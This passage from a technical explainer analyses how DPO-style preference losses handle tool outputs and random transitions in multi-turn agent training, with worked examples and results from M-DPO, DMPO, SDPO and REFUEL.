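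The proof uses two linear equations for each state and action. The new reward's average under the old probabilities must equal the true average, and its average under the new probabilities must equal the target. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

Suppose the tool succeeds half the time in training and 90% of the time after an upgrade. The true rewards, 2 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, average 1 in training and 1.8 after the upgrade, so calling the tool becomes more attractive. Rewards of −4 for a good result and 6 for a bad one also average 1 in training, but after the upgrade they average 0.9 · (−4) + 0.1 · 6 = −3. Someone who knew only the best policy for the old tool couldn't rule out this second set of rewards, and a policy trained on them with the upgraded tool would learn to avoid calling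 it.

The theorem covers rewards inferred from a Q-function or from anything computed from one, including a policy. It doesn't cover rewards fitted to comparisons of complete transcripts, which would show that people prefer aa to ab. The theorem also describes a worst case. A real learning method would probably not produce −4 and 6, but that would be because of the method's own tendencies, not the data.

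Keeping the old policy isn't safe either. At β = 1, the best policy calls the upgraded tool with probability σ(1.8 − 1) ≈ 0.69, but a model trained with the old tool would still call it half the time. The model's probabilities alone aren't enough to work out how to adjust its policy.

### Scoring the tool's tokens as the model's own

The opposite mistake is to treat the whole transcript as a completion. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, including the tool's, so software written for ordinary DPO will add up the log ratios of all of them. Training can then lower the loss by raising the probability the model assigns to good tool results, even though the model doesn't choose those results.

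If the reference model predicts the tool's results correctly, this loss has the same solution as the original two-token example. The trained model chooses *a* as its first token 61% of the time and assigns probability 0.88 to a good result after it, although the tool still succeeds only half the time. The loss has replaced the average value of the results, 1, with the soft value log((e² + 1)/2) ≈ 1.43, which applies when the agent can influence which result comes up.

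Levine described this optimism in a 2018 tutorial on control as inference, an approach that finds good actions by assuming a good outcome and inferring what led to it. If the inference can change the transition probabilities, lucky transitions become part of the explanation. Holding those probabilities fixed restores the ordinary average over transitions.

The table compares three tools whose results all average 1, with a safe alternative worth 1 and β = 1. It gives the probability of calling the tool under the best policy and under the policies that the two losses favour with unlimited comparisons:

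| Tool's result | Best policy | DPO on the model's tokens | DPO on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 0, equally likely | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 10 one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 50% | 34% | 99.9% |
| −8 one time in ten, otherwise 2 | 50% | 66% | 71% |

Scoring all tokens is far worse for the tool with a rare large reward. Even if the safe reply were worth 2, twice the tool's average, this loss would favour calling the tool 99.7% of the time, while the best policy would call it only 27% of the time. For the tool with rare disasters, both losses make the model call it too often.

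### Masking tool tokens

Developers avoid this optimism by masking outside tokens, which leaves them out of the loss but keeps them as context for the model's later tokens. Xiong and colleagues point out that one argument for the masked loss is incomplete. It says that a transcript's probability is the product of the model's and the tool's probabilities, so the tool's probabilities cancel in the ratio between the trained model and the reference model, leaving only the model's tokens. The cancellation is correct, but the ordinary DPO formula assumes that training can give each transcript any probability, and training cannot change the tool's probabilities.

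They therefore recommend the masked loss, which they call M-DPO, only for deterministic outside text. Their own case meets this condition, because a Python interpreter returns the same output for the same code. The models solved mathematics problems in up to six rounds of reasoning and code. For each problem, the software sampled 30 transcripts, checked the final answers and paired a correct transcript with an incorrect one. Training repeated this over three rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and MATH, after supervised fine-tuning and after further training with each loss:

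| Model | Fine-tuned: GSM8K, MATH | DPO on all tokens: GSM8K, MATH | M-DPO: GSM8K, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5, 46.1 | 81.7, 48.9 | 83.9, 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3, 46.4 | 79.1, 48.9 | 81.5, 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8, 42.7 | 79.8, 45.1 | 82.3, 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1, 51.0 | 85.2, 53.1 | 86.3, 54.5 |

Masking gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points in every comparison. It also did better in all eight comparisons that used KTO, a related loss that takes single labelled transcripts instead of pairs. Some of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce gains in all 16 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the interpreter's messages interferes with learning to reason. This is plausible even though the interpreter is deterministic, because a model can't always predict what its code will print. The unmasked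 loss can fall because these predictions improve, even if the code doesn't.

The choice of reference model had a larger effect. The M-DPO runs in the table used the previous round's policy as the reference, which lets the model move further from its starting point over time. With a fixed reference, Gemma-1.1-7B reached 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH, below the unmasked result.

When outside text is random, as replies from people are, Xiong and colleagues propose training a separate network to estimate V and adding the estimated luck terms to the comparison. In the example, the luck terms of aa and ab differ by 2, and including them restores the correct prediction of σ(2). They leave this for future work and note that it blurs the distinction between DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning, since one of DPO's advantages was that it didn't need a value network.

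### Weighting turns and matching lengths

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the objective. They replace the drift penalty on the policy with a penalty on its occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. The formal solution has one normalising constant for all states, and dividing by a discounted length makes this constant cancel between transcripts of different lengths. The resulting loss, DMPO, multiplies the log ratio of turn t, counted from 0, in a transcript of T turns by

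φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

The first turn has weight 1 and later turns have smaller weights. For γ = 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. As γ approaches 1, they approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so they never become equal.

Shi and colleagues motivate this change by arguing that ordinary DPO's normalising constants depend on the state and so can't cancel over several turns. They do cancel when transitions are deterministic, because the soft values telescope. When transitions are random, DMPO doesn't remove the luck terms: it too predicts 1/2 for aa against ab. Its formal solution would make lucky states more frequent, which no policy can do if chance selects them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be unable to reach this solution and that no loss rigorously optimises the objective in general multi-turn environments. They regard DMPO as a good approximation.

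Tests of DMPO used simulated shopping, elementary science experiments and household tasks. The preferred transcripts came from experts and the rejected ones from the model. When the rejected transcripts included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons. Most differences were small. The largest gain was from 0.641 to 0.666 on shopping, and the largest loss was from 0.474 to 0.433 on household tasks. With cleaner data, DMPO was compared with a method that repeatedly collects new transcripts and trains on them with DPO. DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks and the other method scored 0.685. On shopping, they scored 0.701 and 0.698 respectively.

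Small values of γ worked best with the noisy transcripts and large values with the clean ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to late turns full of meaningless text, an effect that has little to do with normalising constants.

*SDPO* (2025), a later method for agents in social dialogues, keeps the occupancy measure but argues that DMPO's derivation applies the discount factor twice and divides by length without a rigorous justification. It instead selects a segment with the same number of turns from each of the two conversations, so the constants cancel without any division. The segments are chosen around a turn in which the agent made an error. Luck can still affect the comparison when the lengths are equal, as with the transcripts aa and ab.

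### Averaging over luck

Methods that estimate expected reward directly, such as PPO and GRPO, need only the mask. The tool's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, and averaging over many transcripts also averages over the tool's results. A sensible search that happens to return nothing useful still counts against the model in that transcript, which makes training noisier but doesn't bias the estimate of expected reward.

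Gao and colleagues bring the same averaging to a method that resembles DPO. Their algorithm, REFUEL, treats each reply as one action and repeats four steps:

1. The current model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. From that point, it writes two independent replies.
3. Both conversations continue to the end, and a reward model scores each one.
4. Training adjusts the new policy so that the difference between the two replies' log ratios, divided by a constant η, is as close as possible to the difference between the two scores.

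Random outcomes before the chosen turn are the same in both conversations, so they cancel when the scores are subtracted. Later random outcomes still affect the scores, but step 4 minimises the squared error, so the best prediction is the average score difference, which equals the difference between the two replies' Q-values under the current policy. The tool that returns 10 one time in ten scores 9 more than the safe reply with probability 0.1 and 1 less with probability 0.9. The average difference is 0, so REFUEL keeps the correct probability of 50%, whereas masked DPO gives 34%.

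This requires numerical scores, since "better" and "worse" don't show the size of a difference. It also requires enough samples, because there is a 35% chance that ten calls to this tool never produce the large reward. The penalty doesn't keep the model near its starting point, since each round it measures drift from the previous policy.

Gao and colleagues prove that some policy from the training rounds does nearly as well as any comparison policy, if the regression is accurate and the training conversations cover the situations and replies that the comparison policy would produce. Their proof allows random transitions.

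In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B played the user, Llama-3-8B was the model in training, and GPT-4 judged the replies. REFUEL outperformed DPO and other single-turn methods, especially in later turns, and the 8B model trained with it outperformed the 70B model in long conversations. The gain may come from the histories used in training rather than from better handling of the user's unpredictability. Single-turn methods often train only on the last reply, after a history that another model wrote, whereas REFUEL trains on histories that the current model produced. Gao and colleagues emphasise this difference. A test could separate the two explanations by giving all methods the same histories and varying only how unpredictable the user is.
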